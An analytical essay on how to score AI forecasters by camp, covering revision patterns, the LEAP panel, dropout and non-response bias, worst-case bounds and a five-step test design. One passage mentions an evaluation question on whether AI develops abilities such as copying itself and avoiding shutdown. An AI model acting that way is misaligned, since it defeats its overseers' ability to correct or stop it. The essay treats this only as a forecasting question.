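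Last-forecast scoring favors a camp whose members revise more often, provided their revisions are usually improvements. Suppose members of both camps would give the same answer if asked on the same day: 10% in January, 50% from July and 90% from November. The concerned people answer in January and update in July and November, while the skeptics answer only in January. The event happens at the end of December.

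Scoring each camp on its last forecasts gives the concerned camp a signed error of −10 percentage points and the skeptics −90. Averaging over the year moves the concerned camp's error to about −63 and leaves the skeptics' at −90. A narrower gap remains because the skeptics' January answers still count in December. Only comparing forecasts from the same date shows that the camps never disagreed. The skeptics would have had the same unearned advantage if they had been the ones who kept updating.

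Scoring only the last forecast can also undo the benefit of labeling each forecast by the camp its forecaster belonged to at the time. Suppose A was a skeptic when saying 10% and joined the concerned camp before saying 90%. If only the last forecast counts, the concerned camp gets a small error of −10, and the skeptical camp gets no error for the 10% forecast, even though A held it as a skeptic for half the period. To measure how skeptics' forecasts turned out, a scorer therefore has to include the ones that people later replaced.

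### The panel's repeated question on AI's impact

The cleanest way to measure revisions is to ask the same people the same question twice. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to do this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It asked the panel in the first round, in mid-2025, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, and asked again in the eighth round, in April and May 2026.

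Panelists answered on a ten-point scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, and the expected level is the average weighted by those probabilities.

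| Group | Expected level, mid-2025 | Expected level, April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 people who answered both rounds, so they don't reflect people joining or leaving, though those who left might have revised differently. In nine months, the superforecasters moved to slightly above where the experts had started, and the gap between the two groups shrank by about half. A scorer who kept only the newer answers would lose most of the evidence that superforecasters had expected less.

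Most individual answers changed little, although the averages rose. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by as much. The level that people thought most likely changed more clearly. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and that level also replaced "technology of the decade" as the superforecasters' most common choice.

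A forecaster can expect AI to have a larger impact without expecting it to be more dangerous. Agriculture and electricity rank high on the scale because they changed so much, whether or not people think the changes were good. The superforecasters, who raised their impact forecast the most, were also the most optimistic. In the same survey, 69.8% of them expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. Counting their revisions as moves toward the concerned camp would misclassify many of them.

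### Repeated questions about catastrophe

LEAP's later rounds don't provide a similar comparison for danger. In the ninth, in May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't compare these figures with any earlier LEAP round. The tenth round, described in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about benefits such as longer lives and economic growth.

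The 2022 tournament is a poor substitute for the missing first round because its participants were different, and LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. The tournament's median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, much higher than LEAP's experts gave four years later, but this difference could arise without anyone lowering a forecast.

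Survey questions also have to keep the same wording from round to round. In a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, the share of AI researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question's wording. If the wording changed between rounds, a scorer could mistake that 13-point difference for a change of mind.

One catastrophe question gets regular forecasts, but they come from AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that reports the median forecast of four models. In September 2026, the median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The dashboard uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family, so a new release can change which models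 are forecasting as well as the available evidence.

Replacing one model with another can shift the median even if no model changes its forecast. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave the lowest of the four forecasts, 1.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the highest, 7.5%. If a new model that also forecast 7.5% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise from 6% to at least 6.75%. To measure a real revision, a scorer would have to compare each model's forecast with the same model's earlier one.

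### Why revisions should average zero

Revisions can reveal bias before anyone knows the outcome, which makes them useful for questions about 2040 or 2100. If forecasters expect future evidence to raise their estimate on average, they have a reason to raise it now. A rational forecaster's expected revision is therefore zero (the martingale property).

In the LEAP forecasts for 2050, the median expert gave a 1% chance of catastrophe if AI progress is slow up to 2030, 5% if it is rapid, and 2% overall. A forecaster who gives all three estimates, and thinks progress will be either slow or rapid, must put the chance of rapid progress at 25%, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. When the forecaster finds out how fast progress was, there is a 75% chance that the overall estimate will fall by one percentage point and a 25% chance that it will rise by three, so the average revision is zero.

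A scorer can look for bias by averaging a camp's revisions across many questions. If the later forecasts are consistently higher than the earlier ones, the earlier ones were probably too low. The scorer calculates the signed error using the later forecast in place of the outcome, so there is no need to wait until 2040.

Upward and downward revisions should cancel out in size on average, but they need not be equally frequent. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give the example of a politician who will win an election unless she makes a gaffe before the vote. With three days left and a 50% chance of a gaffe each day, her chance of winning starts at 12.5%, then rises to 25%, 50% and 100% as the days pass without a gaffe. An observer who raises the forecast three times in a row has made no mistake, because a gaffe on any of those days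 would have reduced it to zero.

A forecast of catastrophe should fall slightly with each safe year. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe within 75 years and thinks it equally likely to strike in any year that begins safely. After five years without one, the chance for the remaining 70 years is about 18.8%. The small chance of a jump to 100% balances these reductions. So a concerned camp whose forecasts drift downward for years has not necessarily been alarmist.

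The martingale property, that the expected revision is zero, holds for probabilities and averages but not for medians. This is a problem because forecasts of AI progress are often median dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2028 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2040, so the median is 2028. New evidence is equally likely to change the 60% to 45% or to 75%. The expected probability is still 60%, but the median will either stay at 2028 or jump to 2040, so on average it moves six years later. A scorer should therefore track the probability that a milestone arrives by a fixed date.

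### How much a forecaster should revise

Augenblick and Rabin also show how large revisions should be. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast probability. Uncertainty is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so people should change their minds a lot only if they are learning a lot.

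In the example with two coins, the forecast starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin comes up tails, the forecast falls to zero and stays there, for a movement of 0.0625. If it comes up heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, equal to the initial uncertainty.

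Forecaster A's path looks unusual by this standard. Going from 10% to 90% and then to 100% when the event happens gives a movement of 0.65, compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.09. A rational forecaster at 10% has at most a one-in-nine chance of ever reaching 90%, since a higher chance would push the average of their future forecasts above 10%. One such jump could be bad luck, but if A made similar jumps on half of a long list of unrelated questions, A's early forecasts would clearly have been too low.

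Real forecasters revise too much. Augenblick and Rabin analyzed nearly 600,000 forecasts that 3,408 people made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. The tendency also varied from person to person. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at about 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Camps could therefore differ in how much they revise because of who belongs to them.

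Excess movement mainly reflects a habit of swinging back toward 50%, which forecasters can do from above or below, so it doesn't show that forecasts lean in one direction. People who start too low and then respond correctly to each new piece of evidence may show no excess movement. The simple average of the revisions is the better test of whether they started too low.

### Repeated revisions after a big release

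One reason people might keep revising in the same direction is that they underreact to important news. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters are similar, they might revise too much after a minor benchmark result and too little after a major new model.

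For a forecast to go from 10% to 90%, new evidence has to multiply the odds by 81, from 1:9 to 9:1. Someone who gave that evidence half its proper weight would multiply the odds by only 9, the square root of 81, and stop at 50%. If they later gave it full weight, they would revise from 50% to 90%. A scorer would see two upward revisions, both caused by the same AI model.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi makes a similar complaint about the many people who brought their predictions forward in November 2026 in response to a METR report on how fast Anthropic was progressing. He argues that AI companies had already described their internal pace, so people should have made many of these revisions months earlier. If he is right, this is evidence of a predictable delay. But he also worries that some people have overreacted and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. If so, some of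 their next revisions should be toward later dates.

The dated revisions from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, show how hard it is to infer a pattern from only a few revisions. In late December 2025, the group moved its predictions later. tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'* reports that Kokotajlo, the project's leader, gave a new estimate of around 2030.

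Then the predictions moved earlier three times. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could take over a company's software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update added results from newly evaluated models, and one of these, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of how capable such an AI would need to be. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave slightly earlier dates again. In November, after the METR report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

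Three revisions in a row are weak evidence of a steady underestimate of AI. If each revision were equally likely to move the date earlier or later, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The run also began right after a move in the opposite direction, and a scorer who started counting in mid-2025 would find no consistent direction. The dates are also medians, and not all are for the same milestone.

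### Shared news and small samples

One surprising model can change the answers of many of LEAP's hundreds of respondents at once, as with the public figures who changed camp. Augenblick and Rabin allow for this in their own data by treating forecasts about the same event as related. LEAP's repeated question concerns a single outcome, so the 264 pairs of answers to it are much closer to one independent observation than to 264.

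The upward shifts of 0.20 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters are also about as large as ordinary news might produce. Suppose a panelist's uncertainty about AI's level in 2040 has a standard deviation of one point, and so a variance of 1. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster's expected squared revision equals the expected fall in variance. If news arrives evenly over 15 years, nine months should remove about 5% of the variance. A typical revision would then be the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22 points, in either direction. If everyone read the news the same way, the group's average would shift by that much. The experts' shift is about this size, and the superforecasters' is larger but not extraordinary.

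The superforecasters' upward revision fits their record on forecasts that have come due. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. But the revision and the record probably reflect many of the same model releases, so they shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence.

The public's forecasts show the problem with relying on revisions alone. The public also badly underestimated AI progress, yet it raised its impact forecast by only 0.07 points. Someone who ignores the news and says 20% every year will pass a test based on revisions, whether the right answer is 20% or 1%, because there are no revisions to average.

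Even with unrelated questions, the test needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who started at 60% when they should have started at 50%, then responded correctly to all later evidence. A test of whether the average revision was zero detected the mistake 11% of the time with 10 questions, 20% with 30 and 52% with 100. The excess-movement test detected it 5% or 6% of the time, about as often as it would wrongly flag a rational forecaster. By May 2026, LEAP had repeated one question from its opening round.

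## Non-response and dropout among scored forecasters

A camp's score covers only the forecasts its members made. LEAP's comparison of its first and eighth rounds, for instance, covered the 264 people who answered both. People who decline to take part, skip questions or leave can therefore change a camp's record even if nobody changes their views or their camp.

### Kinds of missing forecasts

Someone who refuses an invitation leaves no forecasts, and usually no record of which camp they belong to. Refusals don't affect the scores of those who took part, but they can make it harder to generalize from the skeptics in a study to skeptics at large. If the people who find AI risk too far-fetched to discuss are the most likely to refuse, the skeptics who take part will be unusually moderate. Their errors may then be weak evidence of how accurate the typical skeptic is.

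When a participant skips a question but stays in the study, the camp's average mixes people who answered different questions. Suppose every member of a camp would have an error of +0.1 on one question and +0.5 on another. The camp's average error is +0.3 if everyone answers both, but the average over all the answers falls to about +0.23 if half the members skip the second question. The scorer can fix this by averaging the errors within each question first and then averaging the two results. But that works only if the people who skipped a question would have answered it much like the others, and they may have skipped it because they knew less about it.

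Some scorers fill in missing forecasts. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, explains that the benchmark enters 50% wherever an AI model has given no forecast. These entries are right on average if half the events happen, but 40 percentage points too high on average if only a tenth do. A camp that skipped many questions about unlikely disasters would therefore look alarmist. ForecastBench limits the problem by requiring models to answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on its leaderboard.

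When a forecaster misses a round, a scorer can often reuse their forecast from an earlier one, though it may be a poor substitute if a major AI model came out in between. Forecasters may also be more likely to miss the rounds in which forecasting is hardest. Clements (2021), in *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?*, notes that fewer forecasters seem to answer the European Central Bank's survey when the economic outlook is more uncertain, perhaps because a forecast then takes more work. A camp whose members skip the hardest rounds will look more accurate than one whose members always answer.

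When forecasters leave a study permanently, a scorer can still count their earlier forecasts as the questions resolve, so only their later forecasts are missing. Dropout therefore does little harm to a score based on the first round, but it can do a lot of harm to one based on the last round. It can also hide changes of camp. If a skeptic leaves the study and becomes concerned a year later, the scorer may never find out and may keep counting that person as someone who stayed in the skeptic camp.

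### When missing people bias a score

A camp's true average error combines the people who answered and the people who didn't:

true average = (share who answered × their average error) + (share missing × their average error)

Non-response shifts a camp's published average error by the share of members missing multiplied by the difference between the average errors of those who answered and those who didn't. Suppose 70% of a camp answers, with an average signed error of −0.10, and the missing 30% would have averaged −0.30. The true average is −0.07 − 0.09 = −0.16, so the published score is off by 0.06. Losing half the camp causes no bias if the missing members would have had the same average error, and even a large difference hardly matters if only 2% are missing.

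Missing forecasters can also distort one kind of score and not another. Their errors might have been twice as large as everyone else's, but too high as often as too low. In that case, leaving them out would improve the camp's Brier score but might not change its average signed error. So evidence that dropouts are bad forecasters isn't enough to show that dropout has hidden a camp's alarmism or complacency.

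### Turnover in the Survey of Professional Forecasters

Economists have more experience with non-response and dropout than people who study AI forecasts do. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968 and is now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, asks a panel every quarter about US growth, inflation and unemployment. In February 2008 the bank reported that the panel projected growth of 0.7% for that quarter, down from 2.2% in the previous survey.

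The two figures came from somewhat different groups of forecasters. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, report that 48 forecasters took part in late 2007 and 50 in early 2008, but only 42 took part in both. In the extreme case, the six who took part only in 2007 were all optimists and the eight who took part only in 2008 were all pessimists, which would account for some of the fall.

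This much turnover was normal. Between 1992 and 2006, about 34 forecasters answered each quarter, and about nine of them were absent a year later. Many absences were temporary. Half of the forecasters who missed a quarter answered the next one, counting only absences between each forecaster's first and last surveys. The survey's organizers guessed that workload and vacations were among the reasons, but neither they nor the researchers knew.

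Engelberg and colleagues give an example with four forecasters. A and B expect inflation of 4%, while C and D expect 2%. Nobody changes their mind before the next survey, but one person doesn't answer it. The last column of the table adds the average signed error, in percentage points, if inflation turns out to be 3%.

| Who answers the second survey | Average forecast | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|
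| Everyone | 3% | 0 |
| Everyone except D | 3.3% | +0.3 |
| Everyone except A | 2.7% | −0.3 |

The group's forecasts are unbiased, but one missing answer makes them look too high or too low.

Differences between forecasters lasted from one survey to the next, so such effects were less likely to even out than if the differences had been due to chance. Forecasters who expected higher inflation than their colleagues in one survey tended to do so again, with a correlation of 0.48 between forecasts one year apart, though it fell to 0.11 after four years. Differences in how uncertain they were lasted longer, with a correlation of 0.59 after one year and 0.55 after four. Losing a habitually confident forecaster could therefore affect the panel's results for years.

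Turnover had little effect on some results. Among people who answered both of two surveys a year apart, the median inflation forecast changed by almost the same amount as it did for the whole panel. But in 1998–1999 and 2001–2002, the whole panel seemed to become less certain about inflation, while the people who answered both surveys became more certain.

Restricting the analysis to people who answer every survey can leave no one to analyze. In 2004 the survey's staff considered creating a panel of forecasters who had taken part continuously since 1999, but found that no one had answered every survey. A scorer who followed AI skeptics for ten years and kept only those with complete records might have the same problem.

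The researchers think the problem extends well beyond economics. They say that a difference between the beliefs expressed in two of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's assessment reports might partly reflect a change in who wrote them, as well as what scientists had learned in the meantime. They don't show that this has happened.

### Are leavers less accurate?

Whether turnover biases a score depends on how well the leavers forecast. Clements studied the same US survey from 1991 to 2014, when it had about 39 respondents a quarter. On average, 1.4 people joined and 1.4 left each quarter. Clements counted people as leavers only if they answered none of the next eight surveys, which excludes those who just missed a round.

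Forecasters who dropped out made less accurate last forecasts of economic growth than those who stayed. For growth in the current quarter, the dropouts' average squared error was about 50% larger. Their inflation forecasts were no worse when they gave a single number, but were worse when they assigned probabilities to a set of ranges.

First-time respondents were no less accurate than other respondents at single-number forecasts of growth or inflation. They did worse at giving probabilities for inflation, at least when forecasting further ahead. When Clements allowed for newcomers taking several surveys to learn, their disadvantage on inflation became clearer, but they still forecast growth as well as the others.

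These findings weaken once the analysis allows for lasting differences between individuals by comparing each person's last forecasts with their own earlier ones. Leavers' inflation probabilities no longer look worse, and the evidence that newcomers' probabilities are worse holds only if the analysis assumes that people learn slowly. Leavers' forecasts of current growth still look worse, but that result disappears in a version that allows for errors carrying over from one quarter to the next.

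The original comparison matters more for scoring a camp. Suppose the people who leave have always been poor forecasters and get no worse before they go. Comparing them with their own past would show no change, but their departure would still improve the remaining group's average. Allowing for individual differences helps instead to show whether people forecast worse when they are about to quit, perhaps because they have stopped trying.

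Signed errors, which show directional bias, mostly differed little between leavers and other forecasters. The clearest difference was in forecasts of current growth, which were too low by about 0.05 percentage points on average. Leavers' forecasts were too low by about another 0.04 points, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Because so few forecasters left each quarter, their absence could have changed the panel's average signed error only slightly.

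In *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey took part irregularly, and that those who took part less often tended to make larger errors. As with the US survey, this is better evidence about accuracy than about direction. Inflation forecasters also have no obvious equivalent of the AI camps, so the effects may differ in size on a panel where people leave because they are tired of arguing with the other side.

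### Response and dropout in AI forecasting studies

AI forecasting studies have lost much larger shares of their participants. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, compared with 51% of the experts, who were more worried about AI.

The difference in dropout rates could create a gap between the groups even if leavers differed from stayers by the same amount in both. Suppose the full groups of superforecasters and experts would have had the same average error, but in each group the leavers' errors were 0.2 lower on average than those of the stayers. A score based only on the stayers would be too high by about 0.04 for the superforecasters and 0.10 for the experts. The experts' forecasts would then appear to err 0.06 higher than the superforecasters', only because a larger share of the experts had left.

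The 78 superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament had given a median 0.225% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The 21 AI experts who answered had given a median of 2%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. In both groups, then, most of the people who didn't answer had given a higher estimate than the median of those who did. A scorer who relied on the survey would be using a less worried group than the full set of forecasters.

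Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 89 superforecasters and 14 experts on biological risk answered an opening survey about dangerous pathogens, and 73 superforecasters and 7 experts answered the closing survey. The groups' forecasts changed between the two surveys. People who answered both showed the same changes, so dropout didn't cause them. But this check covers only changes in forecasts, so the people who left could still have been more or less accurate than those who stayed.

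Participants in the tournament had to answer only three of its 14 questions on biological risk, and some of the optional ones had few expert answers. Comparing each person's average score on the questions they chose to answer would therefore compare forecasters on different questions.

The sample was selective even before anyone dropped out, because the organizers had recruited experts partly through groups working on existential risk. Williams expects the biological-risk experts to have been more worried than specialists in that field generally are. About 42% of all the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Even if the result is a fair score for these experts, it could be misleading about their professions.

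Most AI researchers invited to take a survey do not respond. The response rate was 17% in a 2022 survey and even lower in Field's. Nobody knows the non-respondents' views on risk, so response rates can't be calculated for each camp, and either camp could be overrepresented.

No published study appears to compare, for either camp, the accuracy of people who left an AI forecasting study with that of people who stayed. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives no separate score for dropouts. Its finding that accuracy was unrelated to beliefs about risk suggests that losing the more worried members need not have made a group look more or less accurate. However, the finding doesn't rule out an effect on signed errors, which show whether forecasts were too high or too low.

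The tournament's organizers could probably fill much of this gap. Anyone who dropped out after the first stage had already made forecasts, and the outcomes of 38 questions are now known. The organizers could score those early forecasts separately for leavers and stayers, within each level of concern about AI, to see whether the two groups differed in accuracy at the start.

### Worst-case bounds

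Without such data, a scorer can still work out how much difference the missing people could make at most. Suppose a camp has 100 members, and 70 of them forecast an event that then happens. They gave it a 90% chance on average, so their average signed error is −0.10. The other 30 didn't answer.

When an event happens, the lowest possible signed error is −1, for someone who said 0%, and the highest is 0, for someone who said 100%. The camp's true average must therefore lie between these two figures:

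- lowest: 0.7 × (−0.10) + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.37
- highest: 0.7 × (−0.10) + 0.3 × 0 = −0.07

The range is 0.30 wide, the same as the share of members missing. A larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow it. With a response rate of 17%, as in the 2022 survey of AI researchers, the same average error of −0.10 would give a range from about −0.85 to −0.02.

Both ends of the range are below zero only because the event happened, so this question alone can't show bias. Suppose the same camp also forecast an event that didn't happen, and the 70 who answered had an average error of +0.10. The whole camp's average error on that question would lie between +0.07 and +0.37. Across both questions, the members who answered have an average error of zero, but the whole camp's could be anywhere from −0.15 to +0.15, so the camp might lean either way or not at all.

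To establish which way a group erred even in the worst case, the average signed error of those who answered must be too large for the missing members to cancel out. If half of all the events happen and 30% of forecasts are missing, that average has to be beyond about 0.21 in either direction. If more than half the forecasts are missing, no average is large enough, because the absent members could outweigh even the most extreme errors. That would apply to a score based only on the experts who stayed to the end of the 2022 tournament, since 51% of the experts had left.

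Worst cases are usually far-fetched. The −0.37 is possible only if all 30 missing people gave a 0% chance to something their colleagues thought 90% likely. Adding assumptions narrows the range. The table shows how much each of four assumptions would narrow it in the original example, where the event happened.

| Assumption about the 30 missing members | Range for the camp's true average |
|---|---|
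| None | −0.37 to −0.07 |
| On average, they gave the event no higher a chance than those who answered | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| They all gave it at least a 70% chance, as everyone who answered did | −0.16 to −0.07 |
| They averaged 80% in an earlier round, and none has since moved by more than 10 points | −0.16 to −0.10 |
| They had the same average error as those who answered | −0.10 |

The second row would be reasonable if a scorer had grounds to think that the people leaving had low forecasts, perhaps out of embarrassment as AI advanced. The third is harder to defend for a camp with a few extreme members, who may be the least willing to fill in surveys.

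The fourth row requires an earlier forecast from each missing person. Engelberg and colleagues use a version of this assumption, in which no missing forecaster changed their forecast by more than the largest change among people who answered both times. They consider it reasonable because differences between forecasters tend to last. Clements warns that it may be too restrictive if people who miss a survey differ systematically from those who answer. For example, AI forecasters who stop answering because their views have changed radically may have changed their forecasts more than anyone who stayed.

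The assumption in the last row gives a single figure, so scorers often make it without mentioning it. Engelberg and colleagues found no basis for it in the US survey, since nobody knew why people failed to answer. Weighting methods rely on a weaker version, that missing people resemble respondents with the same profession and earlier forecasts.

How long a forecast stays usable depends on what happens after it is made. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament changed both sides' views of the long-run threats very little. The last recorded forecast of someone who dropped out in August is therefore probably close to what they would have said when the tournament ended in October. It is a much weaker guide to what they would have said the next spring, after ChatGPT's release.

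## Ways to test for bias when people switch camps

A fair test of the camps has to start before anyone knows the outcomes, and it needs careful records of what each person believed and when. It doesn't need advanced statistics, but statistical models help if the scorer also wants to know how changing camp affects people's forecasts.

### A test in five steps

The first step is to choose questions on which the camps disagree. Many obvious questions don't qualify. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, which covers the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, reports that participants agreed more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risks. If both camps give an event a 40% chance, its outcome can help show that both are biased in the same direction, but not that one is more biased than the other. A small pilot survey would show which questions divide the camps.

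A test built on benchmark scores may reveal bias about AI capabilities but almost nothing about catastrophe, because a question can divide the camps and still have little to do with danger. In a 2023 study of 22 people, the Forecasting Research Institute found that near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress would do little to change either group's estimate of catastrophe. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Yet learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

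Deadlines matter too, because a question like "Will this happen by 2040?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. An AI solved one in 2026, which gives that forecast a signed error of −0.4. If that hadn't happened, the question could have stayed open until 2040.

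Suppose a camp gives a 60% chance to each of ten events by 2040, and six eventually happen, so its forecasts are unbiased. If three have happened by 2030, a scorer who counts only those three settled questions will get an average error of −0.4 and wrongly conclude that the camp is complacent. The scorer should wait for each question's deadline, or use questions with deadlines a year or two away.

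The people in the study also shouldn't decide the outcomes. In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asks whether more than half the panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If enough skeptics left the panel, the answer could change from no to yes without any change in AI.

The second step is to record each person's risk estimate and forecasts in the same sitting. Everyone should answer the same risk question, with the same definition of catastrophe and the same deadline. It also helps to ask which camp people think they belong to, what work they do and how much they know about AI, because nobody can reliably reconstruct these answers later.

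Third, the scorer should publish the rule for assigning forecasts to camps before the first outcome is known. For testing whether skeptics' forecasts were too low, the best main rule is to use each forecaster's camp on the date of the forecast. The scorer should also decide in advance where to set the threshold between the camps, how to treat missing forecasts and how much weight to give people who forecast often. A scorer who makes these choices after seeing the forecast errors can usually find a combination that favors one side.

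Fourth, the scorer should keep dated records for everyone, including people who switch or leave. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, simulated a survey whose members came and went at realistic rates. Some methods of combining forecasts needed people with overlapping records, so the researchers had to drop everyone else. Those methods became less accurate relative to a plain average of all the forecasts, partly because dropping people discarded information.

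The last step is to publish the results under several labeling rules, along with the number of switchers and the average error for everyone together. If the skeptics' average is clearly below zero under both the starting label and the label at forecast date, switching can't explain the finding. Results based on final labels, or only on people who never switched, are still worth including because they show how far a careless scorer could have gone wrong, but they should carry less weight. Each average should also include a worst-case range for the missing forecasts.

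### Using the risk estimate instead of a camp

If everyone has given a numerical risk estimate, the scorer can do without a threshold and look at how signed error changes as the estimate rises. Suppose the results look like this:

| Risk estimate when forecasting | Average signed error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | −20 |
| 1% | −10 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 30% | +5 |

The error rises by about ten points for each tenfold increase in the risk estimate. People at around 10% are unbiased, those below it err toward complacency, and those above it err slightly toward alarm. Someone who moves from 9% to 11% would change camps under a 10% threshold, but their expected error changes by less than a point.

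Who is biased depends on where the line lies relative to zero, so the slope alone doesn't show it, just as the gap between two camps doesn't. If the line runs from −40 to −10, everybody underestimated AI, and the least worried people underestimated it most.

The choice of scale can also affect the result. On an ordinary scale, nearly all the skeptics in the 2023 study would be bunched near zero. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, the skeptic who started at 0.0000001% would be six steps below one at 0.1%, and could change the slope of the fitted line. Ranking people from least to most worried avoids both problems, though it treats a move from 1% to 2% the same as a move from 20% to 40% if both moves pass the same number of people.

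*What did forecasters get right and wrong* comes close to this analysis. It divides participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into four groups by short-run accuracy and compares their estimates of long-run risk. A test for bias would have to use signed error instead of accuracy, and only the AI questions. Because all four AI outcomes happened, the test could show only whether the less worried participants underestimated them by more than the others did.

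Murphy and colleagues give some reason to try this with LEAP. They found that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. If the experts had all given similar forecasts, there would be little disagreement for their views of risk to explain.

### Comparing people with themselves

A scorer can also compare each switcher's errors before and after the switch. In the eight-forecaster example, S1 and S2 go from −40 points as skeptics to +20 as members of the concerned camp. Lasting traits, such as a person's training or taste for extreme probabilities, largely cancel out because they are present both before and after.

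The 60-point change describes the conversion of S1 and S2. It doesn't measure the bias of either original camp, which was −25 for the four starting skeptics in round one and +15 for the four concerned people. Comparing only switchers leaves out most members of both camps.

S3 and S4 are still useful as a check. If the second round's questions were easier to overestimate, S3's and S4's errors would have risen too, and the scorer could subtract that rise from the switchers' change. In the example, their errors stay at −10, so the switchers' full 60-point change remains.

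People often switch camps just after an unusually bad result, which can make their forecasting seem to improve after the switch when it hasn't changed. In the example with 100 unbiased skeptics, the ten people who joined the concerned camp each had an error of −80. Suppose they keep giving new milestones a 20% chance, and a fifth of those milestones occur. Their average error goes from −80 to zero, although they forecast as before.

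People who switch camps after unusually poor forecasts may score better afterward because of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The scorer can reduce this bias by leaving out the outcomes that prompted the switch. Better still, the scorer can ask each person for a forecast on the same unresolved question before and after the switch, and see how far it moved.

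### Scoring arguments and models

Written scenarios and forecasting models keep the same predictions when their authors switch camps. *AI 2027* made the same predictions in 2026 as on the day it came out, so it can be scored without choosing between Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier and later views.

But a scorer can still change which predictions count. In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues estimated real progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they used and how they combined them. They had dropped some older predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. They also wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure for the prediction with the biggest error, which was about public attention to AI. Both the removals and the doubt may be reasonable, but a scorer who wants a fixed test has to keep the list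 of predictions unchanged, as well as the document.

A forecaster's record can also differ from that of a model he built. Eli Lifland's forecasting model gave December 2028 as its median date for a superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030 because he suspected the model had flaws. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. If he is right, the model was more biased toward early dates than he was, and treating its error as his would exaggerate his bias.

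A forecast's conditions also matter. The group now says its dates assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. If governments slow development and the predicted AI arrives late, that wouldn't show that the forecasts were wrong. The scorer would have to estimate when it would have arrived without the slowdown.

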